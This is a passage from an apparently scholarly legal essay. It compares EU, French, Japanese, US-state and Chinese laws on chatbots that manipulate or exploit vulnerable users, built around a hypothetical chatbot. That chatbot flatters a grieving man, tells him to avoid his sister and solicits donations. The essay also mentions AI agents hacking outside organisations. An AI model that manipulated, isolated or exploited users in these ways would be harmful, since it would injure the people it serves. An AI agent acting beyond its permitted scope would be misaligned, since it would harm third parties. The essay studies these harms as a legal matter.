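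The Act's first prominent enforcement case concerns hacking rather than manipulation. Euronews reported in October 2026 that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers those incidents, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The investigation is unlikely to settle what "purposefully manipulative" means or how much harm counts as significant.

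### The grieving man and the EU ban

If the company offered its chatbot in the EU, the authority would probably find nothing subliminal in it, since the man could read all of its messages. The claims about the shelter and blood pressure could count as deceptive if they proved false.

The strongest part of the case would be that the chatbot manipulated him with nightly praise and advice to avoid his sister. Article 5(1)(b), which protects people who are vulnerable because of age, disability or their social or economic situation, may not cover grief. But the European Commission suggests that exploiting a state anyone may experience, such as loneliness, can fall under Article 5(1)(a). If the chatbot learned these tactics because they increased donations, the company could not rely on its founder's good intentions. It would have to show that it had tested for such behaviour and tried to prevent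 it.

The authority would also need evidence that the tactics changed his decisions. The logs might show that he gave little until the chatbot began to criticise his sister, then much more. Whether the harm was significant would depend largely on his finances, since losing $40,000 could ruin a man with modest savings but hardly affect a rich one. Even if the authority fined the company, the man would need a separate legal claim to get his money back.

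In the political version, the same praise, isolation and loss should lead to the same decision. But if officials regarded the movement as extremist and added harm to democracy to the man's financial loss, the company might lose the political case and win the religious one, even though the chatbot used the same tactics in both.

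## Laws against exploiting a person's weakness

Some laws focus on the condition of the person being influenced, whereas the EU ban on manipulative techniques focuses mainly on what an AI system does. If someone takes advantage of a person who is ill or terrified, a court can act without deciding whether the doctrine that person heard was true. France adopted this approach for religious groups in 2001, Japan for donations in 2022, and the EU for AI systems in Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act. The danger is that officials will treat strong faith as a weakness that others are exploiting.

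### Abuse of weakness in France

French criminal law already made it an offence to exploit the weakness of minors and of people made vulnerable by age, illness, disability or pregnancy. The first draft of the 2001 About-Picard law, named after its sponsors, would have added an offence of "mental manipulation". Churches and France's human rights commission objected, so legislators instead extended the existing offence to cover people in a state of "psychological or physical subjection".

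The person's state of subjection had to result from serious or repeated pressure, or from techniques capable of altering their judgement. The offence also required the offender to fraudulently abuse that state and lead the person to do, or fail to do, something seriously harmful to them. The maximum penalty was three years in prison and a fine of €375,000, with higher maximums for leaders of groups that created or exploited subjection.

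Jougla (2015), in *Panorama des décisions rendues en matière d’abus de faiblesse*, surveys the early cases. Jougla is a former lawyer and a firm opponent of such groups, but he quotes the judgments at length. In the first case, a court in Nantes convicted Arnaud Mussy, the leader of a small group called Néo-Phare, in 2004. Mussy taught that an apocalypse was coming and that a chosen few would then save humanity with the help of extraterrestrials. He presented himself first as a prophet and eventually as the Messiah. When the events he had predicted for February 24, 2002 did not happen, he offered his followers an explanation.

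The court found that members ate little and talked day and night until they were exhausted. They went through humiliating tests and watched staged paranormal events, and Mussy expelled two people who didn't take these events seriously. He urged his followers to break with the outside world. One follower asked to work half-time to be more available to the group, and lost a job they had held for 13 years. Another needed hospital treatment for a mental disorder that an expert attributed to the oppressive atmosphere. A third killed himself, but the court didn't count his death against Mussy, because nothing suggested that Mussy wanted members to hurt themselves.

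Mussy insisted that he had always been sincere. Psychiatrists found him "neither convincing nor convinced", and the appeals court also doubted his sincerity. But the trial court based its finding of intent on his admission that he had asked followers to cut their outside ties, which a sincere leader could also admit. Mussy received a three-year suspended sentence, and the appeals court added a €10,000 fine.

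Most of this evidence has nothing to do with theology, but the trial court also counted unreserved belief in "apocalyptic theses" as part of the serious harm. Many Christians and Muslims expect the world to end, and most of them believe it without reservation. Mussy had asked for little money, so the judges couldn't cite financial ruin, but they could have relied on the lost job and the illness and left the belief out.

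A later case is better evidence that the offence can be neutral. In 2012 a court in Bordeaux convicted Thierry Tilly, who had persuaded eleven members of one family that Freemasons and others were plotting against them. He said he worked for a secret international organisation that could protect them. Over nine years he isolated them, told them different stories about one another and took their money. For much of that time he controlled them remotely, as a chatbot would have to, by telephone and email.

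Courts have also acquitted defendants. In 2012 judges in Toulouse cleared a leader named Le Dinh of abusing weakness because money had passed in both directions within his community. In another case, an appeals court in Montpellier noted that followers had kept their jobs and their contacts outside the group. Jougla complains that defendants win by getting judges to consider each practice separately, when the practices break people down in combination. He has a point that pressure can work slowly, but if no single practice is improper, a court that convicts on the combination may be reacting only to an intense religious life.

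### The offence of psychological subjection

Under the 2001 law, creating a state of subjection was not an offence in itself. The Journal officiel's *Loi no 2024-420 du 10 mai 2024* (2024) made it a crime to place or keep a person in subjection, by the same kinds of pressure or technique, if this seriously damages the person's health or leads to a seriously harmful act or omission. Prosecutors no longer have to prove fraudulent abuse, although French law still requires intent. The maximum sentence rises from three years to five if the offender uses an online service or a digital medium, and to seven if a second aggravating circumstance applies, such as a victim whose illness the offender knew about.

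A committee of the Sénat, the upper house, had removed the new offence from the bill. An amendment in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, restored it, on the grounds that the old offence did not deal directly with subjection and that the new one used concepts familiar from criminal law.

Religious-liberty bodies, including the US commission that criticised the use of brainwashing theories, have long objected to the French approach. In 2002 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe asked France to reconsider the About-Picard law and clarify its terms. The law does not list the techniques that alter judgement, which gives prosecutors wide discretion, and a hostile official could include fasting, confession or long hours of repetitive prayer.

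The French government usually answers that it has no legal definition of a sect and prosecutes acts, not beliefs. Tilly's conviction and the wording of the offence, which doesn't mention religion, support this answer, but the judgment against Mussy supports the critics. Parliament could answer much of the critics' objection by stating that holding or abandoning a belief is never in itself a serious harm.

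### Fear and donations in Japan

In July 2022 a gunman killed Shinzo Abe, a former prime minister of Japan. He blamed the Unification Church, which had recruited David Molko in San Francisco, for ruining his family through his mother's donations. That December the Japanese parliament passed a law against unjust solicitation of donations. It covers any organisation, including political ones, that asks individuals for gifts, and it requires officials applying it to respect freedom of religion and of political activity.

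The law forbids several ways of pressuring donors, such as refusing to leave a donor's home or using threats to stop donors from asking anyone for advice. An organisation may not claim to know, through spiritual or other special powers that are hard to demonstrate rationally, that people or their relatives face serious harm, and then play on that fear by saying that a donation is essential to avoid it. A donor who gave in distress because of such a warning can cancel the gift, in some cases up to ten years later. The law also bans asking people to borrow money or sell their homes to donate.

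Organisations must also take care not to suppress a donor's free will, leave the donor's family unable to support itself, or mislead anyone about who is asking and what the money is for. A breach can lead to an official recommendation, but it doesn't by itself entitle the donor to cancel the donation.

Lawyers for former church members thought the law too narrow because it required distress, and many followers had given out of a sense of mission and felt no distress at the time. The requirement stops courts from intervening when believers are content with their donations, but it also means that the most thoroughly persuaded donors get the least help.

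### Whether a rule about spiritual claims is neutral

A judge applying this rule only has to find out what the organisation said and whether the donor was afraid, not whether an ancestor's curse can make a child ill. The rule therefore treats true and false doctrines alike, whichever religion they come from.

The rule isn't neutral between religion and politics, because it applies only to people who claim special powers. A political movement could use the same fear to get the same money by telling a woman that the scientific laws of history will destroy her family unless she funds the revolution. Defenders of the rule can say that spiritual warnings are different because a frightened donor has no way to check them. That distinguishes them from a warning about a burst pipe, which a plumber can check, but the donor has no way to check a claim about the laws of history either.

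A more neutral rule would cover unverifiable warnings that serious harm will come to a particular person or their family unless that person donates. The word "particular" would exclude sermons and mass mailings, including the many election fundraising emails, which often predict disaster. The rule could still apply to a chatbot that knows a user's sister is ill and says a donation will save her. It would also interfere with some sincere religious advice, including the kind of warning that *Molko* protected.

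### The dissolution of the Unification Church

The Japanese government asked a court in 2023 to dissolve the Unification Church. The Tokyo High Court ordered the dissolution in March 2026, and on June 22 the Supreme Court rejected the church's last appeal, which relied on religious freedom. According to AsiaNews' *Japan*, this was the first time the Supreme Court had finalised a religious organisation's dissolution for unlawful acts under the Civil Code. SETN's *高額捐款受害逾1500人 日本最高法院解散前統一教會* (2026) reports that donations to the church harmed more than 1,500 people.

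Kobe Shimbun's *旧統一教会の解散命令確定 最高裁、特別抗告棄却* (2026) reports that the judges weighed the mental and religious effects on members and still found dissolution necessary and unavoidable. Seoul Shinmun's *日 대법원, 옛 통일교 해산명령 확정* (2026) adds that they saw no other effective remedy for the financial and mental harm. Followers may still worship together, but the organisation loses its legal status, and its liquidation continues so that donors can get their money back.

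The stated reasons concern how the church raised money over many years, not whether its teachings are true. France's 2001 law also allowed courts to dissolve groups after repeated convictions, but Jougla reports that no court had done so by 2015. Dissolving a church also affects members who gave willingly and want it to keep their money. Similarly, if a regulator ordered a spiritual chatbot off the market, some of its users would lose a guide they value. The regulator could first order the company to remove a particular tactic, such as discouraging contact with relatives, without changing the chatbot's prayers.

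### The EU's closed list of vulnerabilities

Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act bans AI systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Like the ban on manipulative techniques, it applies only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. But according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, an authority doesn't have to show that the system impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision, since people in these groups may already be less able to protect themselves. Officials therefore don't need to decide, for example, what a convert should have known about a religion.

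The Commission's examples mostly concern safety and money. An AI toy rewards children for climbing furniture and handling sharp objects. A therapeutic chatbot persuades people with mental disabilities to buy expensive medical products. Another system targets people in poor districts with advertisements for predatory loans.

The list is closed, so officials can't add other weaknesses to it. Temporary unemployment and heavy debt may count as a social or economic situation. Loneliness does not, because anyone can experience it. The Commission mentions "grievances" alongside loneliness, which may be a slip for grief. Bereavement would be outside the list by the same reasoning, so a recently bereaved person may lack protection that a recently unemployed person has.

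The gap is narrower than it looks because, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes, Article 5(1)(a) can still apply. But the authority must then prove a manipulative technique and an impaired decision. That is a significant extra burden in cases about companion chatbots, whose most devoted users may well be lonely. Legislators could add recent bereavement to the listed vulnerabilities without much risk to neutrality, since a death certificate proves it. Loneliness would be harder to prove, and an official might judge people lonely because they prefer prayer to socializing.

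The Act gives religious minorities as an example of people in a vulnerable social situation. The sensible reason is that such groups often face discrimination or poverty, which a company could exploit. But a man who adopts a chatbot's unusual creed also joins a religious minority, even if nobody else shares it. If that made him legally vulnerable, his conversion would help to prove that the chatbot had exploited him. Authorities should count only disadvantages that don't depend on accepting the chatbot's teaching.

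### How the laws differ

| Law | Who is vulnerable | What the exploiter must know or intend | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, abuse of weakness | Minors; people with a vulnerability due to age, illness, disability or pregnancy | Fraudulent abuse of the weakness | A seriously harmful act or omission |
| France, psychological subjection | Anyone in a state of subjection due to pressure or techniques | Intent, but not fraud, for creating or maintaining the state | Serious damage to health, or a seriously harmful act or omission |
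| Japan, rule on spiritual claims | Any donor with fears for themselves or their relatives | No proof that the speaker disbelieved the warning | A donation made in distress |
| EU, Article 5(1)(b) | People vulnerable due to age, disability or a social or economic situation | No intent to distort behaviour | Significant harm, actual or likely |

Japan requires the least harm, which is reasonable because the basic remedy is to return the gift. French law allows prison sentences, so it makes sense that it requires intent and serious harm. But French courts interpret harm broadly. The Cour de cassation (2008), the highest criminal court, held that a vulnerable person suffers serious harm by making a will in favour of someone who led them to do it, even though a will transfers nothing until its maker dies.

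The French requirement of intent is the hardest to apply to a chatbot. Software may store the fact that a user is ill without any employee reading it, and in France a company commits a crime only through the people who run or represent it. But because the 2024 offence includes the word "maintain", prosecutors could argue that managers are knowingly keeping users in subjection if they read transcripts showing that those users have stopped sleeping and seeing their families, and leave the system unchanged. The EU rule avoids the problem of intent because "exploitation" means objectively making harmful use of a vulnerability. However, the Commission doesn't automatically treat accidental bias against poor people as exploitation, so a company could argue that its chatbot never singled anyone out.

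### When faith counts as weakness

The most serious objection to these laws is that the reasoning behind them can become circular. A court may explain a woman's decision to give up her career for a small sect by saying she was in subjection, then cite the same decision as proof of the subjection. Nobody reasons this way about a doctor who leaves a good job to work in a war zone. Nothing the woman says can help her, because the more firmly she defends her choice, the more subjected she seems.

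In a 2014 French criminal case, a court acquitted a woman charged alongside her guru. It reasoned that she had come to accept his teachings completely and feared she would "disintegrate" if she disobeyed. The verdict, which went to appeal, was merciful and may well have been right. But it treated an adult believer as not responsible for her actions, and other believers could lose control of their money or children on the same finding.

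Courts could avoid this circular reasoning by considering only weaknesses that existed before the person met the group. Jougla rejects this, and he is right that some groups create the weakness themselves. A cheerful, healthy user could become dependent on a chatbot within months. It would be better for courts to require signs of weakness that could appear in someone with no unusual beliefs. Exhaustion, an untreated illness, and failed attempts to stop using the chatbot would qualify, as similar signs would for a gambler, but certainty about the end of the world would not.

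Jougla suggests that judges consider harm to human dignity, which he thinks would free them from worrying about freedom of belief. That test seems more likely to hide the problem, because someone who thinks it undignified to kneel before a guru is usually making a judgement about gurus.

### The grieving man under each law

France's older offence doesn't list grief as a vulnerability, so prosecutors would rely on psychological subjection. The nightly conversations and the advice to avoid his sister could count as repeated pressure, and the use of a chatbot would raise the maximum sentence. His lost contact with her would help their case, but the Montpellier decision suggests the charge might fail if he still went to work and saw friends. Prosecutors would also need to know his income, because the same court refused to assume that large payments had seriously harmed a woman whose earnings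 it couldn't establish. His sister might be able to join the case as a victim. In 2008 a court in Caen accepted claims from the parents and sister of a group member who had cut off contact with them, though Jougla calls the ruling isolated.

In Japan, the man could not use the rule on spiritual claims, because the chatbot has not threatened him with misfortune. If it had told him that the higher being would let his sister fall ill unless he gave money, he could probably cancel the gifts that followed. The false promise about the shelter would breach the duty not to mislead donors about how their money will be used.

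Article 5(1)(b) probably wouldn't help him, because the chatbot exploited his grief. He is 62, and the European Commission sets no age at which a person becomes "older", but an authority would have to show that the chatbot exploited a weakness due to his age. If he had also been deep in debt and the chatbot had used that to press him for money, he might be covered.

The legal outcome should be the same for the political version, both in France and under the AI Act. French investigators may be less likely to open a case, however, because the 2024 law is officially about sect-like abuses and few people would think first of a political movement. In Japan, suppose the chatbot warned him that his sister would suffer in the coming upheaval unless he gave money. If it based the warning on a theory of history, the rule on spiritual claims would not apply, and he would need another legal ground to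 recover the money.

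## Chatbot laws that list forbidden behaviour

Under the laws on exploited weakness, officials must decide whether a person was in a state of subjection or had a particular vulnerability. Several US states have taken a simpler approach to chatbots by listing things a chatbot may not do, mostly to children, such as encouraging a user to keep their conversations secret. Officials can often find this conduct in a transcript without assessing the user's state of mind or the chatbot's doctrine. But some items are vague, and in writing their list, New York's legislators also took a side in a dispute about whether machines can feel.

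### The pattern in twelve states

By September 2026, twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require companies to tell users they are talking to an AI system, and to have a protocol for users who mention suicide or self-harm.

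Ten of the states also gave minors extra protection, generally by requiring companies to take "reasonable measures" against sexual content, manipulation and emotional dependency. Connecticut went further and banned companies from offering minors a chatbot that is foreseeably capable of certain harmful interactions, so a company could break the law before its chatbot has harmed anyone.

Several of the laws prohibit chatbots from posing as mental health professionals, and Colorado's also covers other licensed professions, including dietitians and attorneys. These rules are easy to apply neutrally because a public register shows who holds a licence. A chatbot that claims to be a prophet does not break these rules, because US states don't license prophets.

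New York was one of the two states without extra rules for minors until October 28, 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed a much stricter law. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that Hochul read out a letter from a mother whose 16-year-old son had died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. Yanes (2026) cites a survey in *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* in which 52 percent of teenagers aged 13 to 17 used AI companions at least a few times a month.

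### New York's twelve features

The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers generative AI systems that hold a conversation and adapt to the user, so it applies to general assistants such as ChatGPT as well as to companion apps. Unless the operator has used an approved method to establish that a user is not a minor, it may not provide a chatbot with design features that:

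- suggest that it is human or alive, or that it feels human emotions
- claim a personal or professional relationship with the user, or the role of an authority figure
- present outputs as its personal opinions or as emotional appeals
- flatter the user or behave sycophantically
- raise the user's emotions when the user hasn't asked about them
- use health or personal information from a previous session or from more than twelve hours ago
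- deceive minors about its "mechanical and non-sentient nature"
- simulate companionship or deceive minors in other ways that the attorney general identifies by regulation
- promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse
- encourage secrecy about the conversations, self-isolation, or not seeking help from professionals or suitable adults
- put engagement ahead of the chatbot's safety guardrails
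- produce or facilitate sexually explicit material

The attorney general can sue for up to $25,000 per violation and for the return of money that the operator obtained through it.

The rule on authority figures avoids the question that troubled the courts in *Ballard*. A chatbot may not claim authority over a child even if the claim is true, so officials don't have to decide whether it really has divine authority. The rule applies equally to chatbots that claim to be a guru, a football coach or a party secretary. It also prevents a church from giving children a chatbot that calls itself their catechism teacher, even if it teaches the catechism faithfully.

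The ban on personal opinions also applies regardless of what the opinion is. But if a 14-year-old asks whether God exists, the chatbot may not reply "I think so", while nothing in this item stops it from replying "Yes, God exists." The bare assertion is probably more persuasive, since it doesn't remind the child that people disagree. A rule against presenting contested matters as settled would address this, but officials would have to decide which matters are contested.

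Secrecy and isolation are better suited to a list. The judges in the Dovydenas case had to separate an instruction to keep a gift secret from the religious reason for it, but under New York's rule the reason doesn't matter. Some cases are still borderline, such as a chatbot that recommends a week of solitary prayer. A court could reasonably read "self-isolate" to mean withdrawing from other people in general, rather than spending any time alone.

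The twelve-hour limit on memory is perhaps the most neutral item, because an engineer can check it against timestamps. It would stop a chatbot from bringing up a child's bereavement night after night, whether to promote a religion, a political party or a subscription. But it would also stop the chatbot from remembering that a pupil has dyslexia, or that a user who sounds cheerful today talked about suicide last week.

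Flattery is much harder to judge. Calling a good poem good isn't flattery, so an official has to consider whether the user deserved the praise. If a chatbot tells a boy that he has a rare spiritual gift, an official who doesn't believe in spiritual gifts might call it flattery for that reason. As with the claims of sycophancy against OpenAI, it would be safer to check whether the chatbot says the same to nearly everyone.

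### Washington's rules for children and for everyone

The Washington State Legislature's *Regulating artificial intelligence companion chatbots* (2026) also takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its modest rules for adults require an operator to disclose, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours, that the chatbot is artificial and not human. The operator must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human, and have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts or talk about harming themselves.

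If the operator knows that a user is a minor, or aims the chatbot at minors, the reminder must appear every hour. The operator must also take reasonable measures against sexual content and against "manipulative engagement techniques", which the law describes as techniques that cause the chatbot to engage in or prolong an emotional relationship with the user. It gives eight examples:

- prompting the user to return for emotional support or companionship
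- excessive praise designed to foster attachment or prolong use
- romantic bonds
- simulated loneliness, guilt or distress when the user wants to leave
- outputs designed to isolate the user from family or friends, or to make the user rely only on the chatbot for support
- encouraging minors to withhold information from parents or other trusted adults
- statements designed to discourage breaks
- requests for gifts or purchases framed as necessary to keep the relationship going

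The split means a company can lawfully use most of these techniques on a user once they turn 18. Legislators can defend this by arguing that adults may choose a flattering companion, just as they may choose flattering friends. This argument is weaker for simulated guilt when a user tries to leave, because few people of any age would choose that.

Three of the examples include the word "designed". If a chatbot learned by itself that criticising a girl's friends kept her talking, the company could argue that nobody had designed those messages. New York's item on isolation doesn't include the word, but the state's law defines all twelve items as "design features", so a company could argue that one stray reply isn't a feature. As with intent in French law, that argument should become much weaker once staff have seen the transcripts.

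Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* (2026) says that individuals can sue under the Washington law. New York's law leaves enforcement to the attorney general. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) warns companies that complying with California's earlier law won't be enough in Washington or Oregon, because the California law restricts manipulative engagement less. Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports that California passed another law in September 2026, which requires companies to assess risks to children and submit to independent audits.

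### Objections from industry

Technology companies objected to New York's bill mainly because of its breadth. CCIA (2026), a trade association, wrote that businesses could not tell in advance whether terms such as "matters personal to the user" applied to their products. It warned that the bill could effectively eliminate adaptive tutoring, creative writing tools and special education software that uses emotion to motivate pupils. It also argued that the ban on encouraging isolation could cover basic public health advice, and that children might move to foreign or underground services.

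In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, The Business Council, an employers' group, gave the example of a chatbot tutor that tells a pupil, "I think you did a great job on that answer." Under the bill, this would be a personal opinion, and it might be flattery too. The group also called the rule on engagement and guardrails circular. This criticism is fair because the rule refers to the chatbot's own guardrails, so a company with few guardrails would have little to override.

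The bill's supporters had an answer on tutoring. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) argues that children who begin with homework and move on to personal subjects are more likely to take the replies as advice from a trusted friend. That is a good reason to cover general assistants, but not to make a tutor that can discuss only fractions avoid praise.

The sponsors answered other objections by amending the bill. The original version, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), would have barred chatbots from calling themselves "I" or "me" and allowed injured people to sue. The final text drops both provisions and exempts tools that only help with research, efficiency or technical problems, provided they can't respond on other topics. A narrow homework tool might qualify, although the exemption doesn't mention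 education. Washington's law expressly exempts narrow classroom tools.

The amendments did, however, make the law stricter on flattery. The first version covered only chatbots that put flattery ahead of a user's safety, while the final version covers any flattery. The first version was probably better for neutrality, because an official could have looked for danger, such as praise for a plan to stop taking insulin, instead of deciding whether the user deserved the praise.

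Washington's bill met similar criticism. The Reason Foundation's *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) objected that the term "excessive praise" would lead to lawsuits about tone and intent. The foundation preferred requirements that can be tested, such as disclosure and crisis protocols, and proposed a defence for companies that meet them in good faith. Those requirements are easier to enforce, but they would do little to stop a chatbot from turning a child against her parents if it also disclosed every hour that it is software. The foundation partly allowed for this, since its proposed defence would not have covered the manipulative techniques.

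Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told LaCasse that in New York it is unclear where "ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins." The attorney general could clarify much of this by publishing sample conversations, which would be more useful if some came from religious and political chatbots.

### Pastoral care and missing tactics

The problem with tutoring also affects religious work. Suppose a church's youth group chatbot asks a boy how he has been feeling since his grandfather's funeral. If he hadn't raised the subject that evening, the question is unprompted and relies on information from an earlier session, both of which are forbidden features. His human pastor could still ask him the same question. New York's law has no exemption for religious organisations. The rule is neutral, because a secular bereavement charity would face the same restriction,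 but believers may reasonably reply that pastoral care is a larger part of religious life than of most charities' work.

A list also doesn't cover behaviour that legislators leave off it. The drafts of New York's law listed encouraging "substantial physical harm to others" as a forbidden feature, but the final version does not. That item would have covered a case like Jaswant Singh Chail's, in which a chatbot encouraged a man who planned to kill the Queen.

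Chatbots can also learn tactics that no legislator has thought of. One might teach a 16-year-old a doctrine every night in a calm, impersonal voice, without praise, opinions or any claim to friendship, and leave out every fact that counts against it. None of New York's twelve items clearly covers that. Washington's eight techniques are only examples, so a court could apply the law to new ones, but only if they engage the child in an emotional relationship or prolong one. Although the state's legislature found that chatbots may influence "user beliefs, feelings, and behaviors", its rule doesn't cover one-sided teaching without such a relationship. That is frustrating for worried parents, but it also keeps the state from regulating religious teaching such as Sunday school.

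New York's attorney general can add features to the list by regulation if they simulate companionship or deceive minors. This lets the law keep up with new tactics, but it could also let the attorney general judge beliefs. The law counts an output as deceptive if it has a tendency to deceive minors, including "credulous and unthinking" ones. An attorney general could apply that label to the young followers of a small sect, as with "credulity" in the EU's consumer directive. The Constitution should prevent that when the beliefs are religious, but the legislature could have removed the temptation by limiting the power to claims about the chatbot, its operator and its use of data.

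### Forbidden ends in Texas

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2025, in force since January 2026, focuses on what a developer or operator intends. It forbids developing or deploying an AI system in a way that intentionally aims to incite or encourage people to harm themselves, harm others or commit crimes. This prohibition protects adults as well as children. The Act also bans a few other purposes, including unlawful discrimination and producing child sexual abuse material.

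This rule is very neutral, because a prosecutor has to prove that the company intended violence or crime, and no creed is relevant to that. But it leaves out nearly everything else in the debate about manipulation. A company can flatter a lonely widow, set her against her family and ask for her savings without intending any of the forbidden results. If a chatbot learns to encourage self-harm because such conversations last longer, the company can also say it never intended this. New York's list would apply to the conversations themselves, at least if the user were a minor.

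A company with an innocent purpose can therefore use almost any technique in Texas, while in New York its ordinary friendliness to children may be illegal.

### China's list

China's rules on human-like AI took effect on July 15, 2026. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reports that they cover services that provide "sustained emotional interaction", but not customer service, education and similar tasks. Platforms must send reminders to people who have used a service for more than two hours without a break, and intervene when users show extreme distress. Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) describes further limits for children.

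China's rules protect adults much more than the American lists do. 香港中通社's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026) reports that a provider may not aim to replace users' social lives, control their psychology or make them dependent. Economic Information Daily lists six forbidden activities. One is excessively flattering users, inducing dependence and damaging their real relationships. Another is emotionally manipulating users into unreasonable decisions that harm their rights and interests.

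But the first item on the same list forbids content that endangers national security or honour, or that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. The state is openly deciding which political doctrines a chatbot may spread, so listing forbidden behaviour doesn't by itself make a law neutral. The December 2025 draft also barred content involving "illegal religious activities", according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026).

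The ban on inducing unreasonable decisions poses a subtler risk, and a democratic legislature could easily copy it. An official may think it unreasonable to leave a career to join a monastery. The rule would be safer if it referred only to the tactic used and a measurable loss.

*价值嵌入与程序防御* (Xin Yanyan, 2026) compares China's draft with the earlier laws of New York and California. Xin, a researcher at Fudan University, concludes that the American laws treat AI as a neutral tool, let users decide how close to get to it, and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide. China's approach, by contrast, builds social values into the design. New York's October law weakens that contrast because it also regulates ordinary warmth from chatbots, though only towards children and people whose age the company hasn't checked.

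### Declaring that chatbots are not sentient

The first version of New York's bill did not mention sentience, the capacity to feel. The State Senate added the clause about a chatbot's "mechanical and non-sentient nature" when it amended the bill. An operator breaks this rule if its chatbot deceives minors about that nature, so the legislature has assumed that no chatbot can feel.

Philosophers dispute this. David Chalmers argued in *Could a Large Language Model Be Conscious?* (2023) that the models of the time probably weren't conscious, but that their successors might be before long. There is no accepted test for consciousness.

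The clause is easiest to defend as a rule about products. No company has shown that its chatbot feels anything. The chatbot's own statements are poor evidence, because it learned to talk about feelings from human writing and its developer can train it to claim or deny them. Children who believe that a chatbot will be lonely may stay online to comfort it. A company that profits when they stay is relying on a claim it can't support, much as the Feijos did when they sold supplements as cancer treatments.

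That comparison, however, supports a narrower rule. New York could have banned claims of sentience as unsupported, without declaring them false, as the FTC did with the Feijos' claims. Another item on the list already does most of this, because it bars chatbots from suggesting to minors that they are alive or feel human emotions, whether or not that is true.

The declaration could discourage accurate answers. If a 15-year-old asks a chatbot whether it can feel anything, the most accurate answer may be that most experts doubt it and nobody knows for certain. A company's lawyers might still prefer a flat "no", since an uncertain answer could mislead a credulous child. And if scientists found good evidence that a future system was sentient, the company would face a penalty for letting it tell minors so, until the legislature changed the law.

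For some people the question is also religious. Someone who believes that spirits can inhabit objects, or that everything has some kind of mind, would not accept that a machine cannot feel. New York doesn't stop anyone from believing this or teaching it to their children. But if a religious group offered children a chatbot that told them, as part of the group's creed, that it was sentient, the state would have to call the teaching deceptive.

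A 2024 Utah law bars state courts and agencies from recognising AI as a legal person. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 also proposed to declare AI systems non-sentient. The Utah rule is easier to justify, because legislators decide who can own property or sue, and they already give those powers to companies, which feel nothing. They have no authority to decide whether something can feel. Washington's disclosure that a chatbot is "not human" avoids the question of sentience, since even people who think chatbots may be sentient agree with it.

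### The grieving man and a girl of fifteen

In New York, the 62-year-old man's case would depend on whether the company had checked his age. If it had, the twelve prohibitions would not apply, and under this law the chatbot could praise him, pose as his spiritual authority and tell him to avoid his sister. If it had not, the company would have provided forbidden features to a user of unverified age, and the attorney general could sue over conversations from January 2027 onwards and seek the return of his $40,000. He would then benefit from a rule meant for children because the company had not checked his age, which is unrelated to how the chatbot treated him.

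Washington's list would not help him, because he is an adult. The company would only have to remind him that the chatbot isn't human, and that doesn't contradict the claim that it transmits a higher being's words. Texas law wouldn't help him either unless the company had wanted him to hurt himself, hurt someone else or break the law. Chinese officials could act on the excessive praise and the damage to his relationship with his sister.

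Suppose the user is a 15-year-old girl who has lost her father, and the chatbot treats her the same way. In New York, the attorney general could rely on the chatbot's role as spiritual guide, its praise, its advice to avoid her sister and its repeated use of the grief she expressed on earlier nights. None of these grounds requires judging whether the higher being exists. In Washington, the advice about her sister would probably be enough to show a violation if the company knew her age and had done little to prevent such messages. It is less clear whether the requests for money would count. The law covers gifts framed as necessary to maintain the relationship with the chatbot, which may not include gifts to please the higher being or fund the shelter.

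The political version should give the same result for the praise, the isolation and the use of her grief. The result might differ on authority, since a court could see a spiritual guide as an authority figure but the voice of a movement as only a campaigner. The court could avoid this difference by asking whether the chatbot told her to defer to its judgement. In China, she would have the same protection from flattery in both versions, but the company's right to spread the political doctrine would depend on whether the government approved of it.

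## Free speech and freedom of thought as limits

New York's list restricts what a company's chatbot may say to children, so a company can ask a court to strike it down under the First Amendment. The court would look at how the state wrote the rule and its reasons for it, and wouldn't have to decide whether anything the chatbot teaches is true. People who want stricter rules sometimes argue that a different right, freedom of thought, obliges governments to stop manipulation.

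### How a US court would review the law

A court would first ask whether the law restricts speech or only conduct, since a rule about conduct needs little more than a sensible reason. If the law restricts speech, the court would check whether that speech belongs to one of the few kinds the government may punish, such as fraud, defamation and incitement to imminent violence.

The state has to justify restrictions on protected speech, and how hard that is depends largely on how the rule is worded. A content-neutral rule, such as a limit on how many notifications an app may send at night, would usually get intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important purpose and a rule that doesn't restrict much more speech than necessary. Content-based rules, which apply because of what speech is about, normally get strict scrutiny. The state must then show a compelling purpose and a narrowly tailored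 rule, and few laws meet that test. Courts are most hostile to viewpoint-based rules, such as one that let a chatbot criticise a religion but not recommend it.

The company in the invented case could also use the First Amendment as a defence if the man sued for damages. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* argues that if the Constitution protects chatbot output, most injury claims will probably fail unless the speech amounts to incitement. This defence is less of a threat to fraud and undue influence, the claims that best fit his case. The First Amendment doesn't protect fraud, and a court that returns a gift because of undue influence is applying a rule that covers all gifts.

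### The case that ended without an answer

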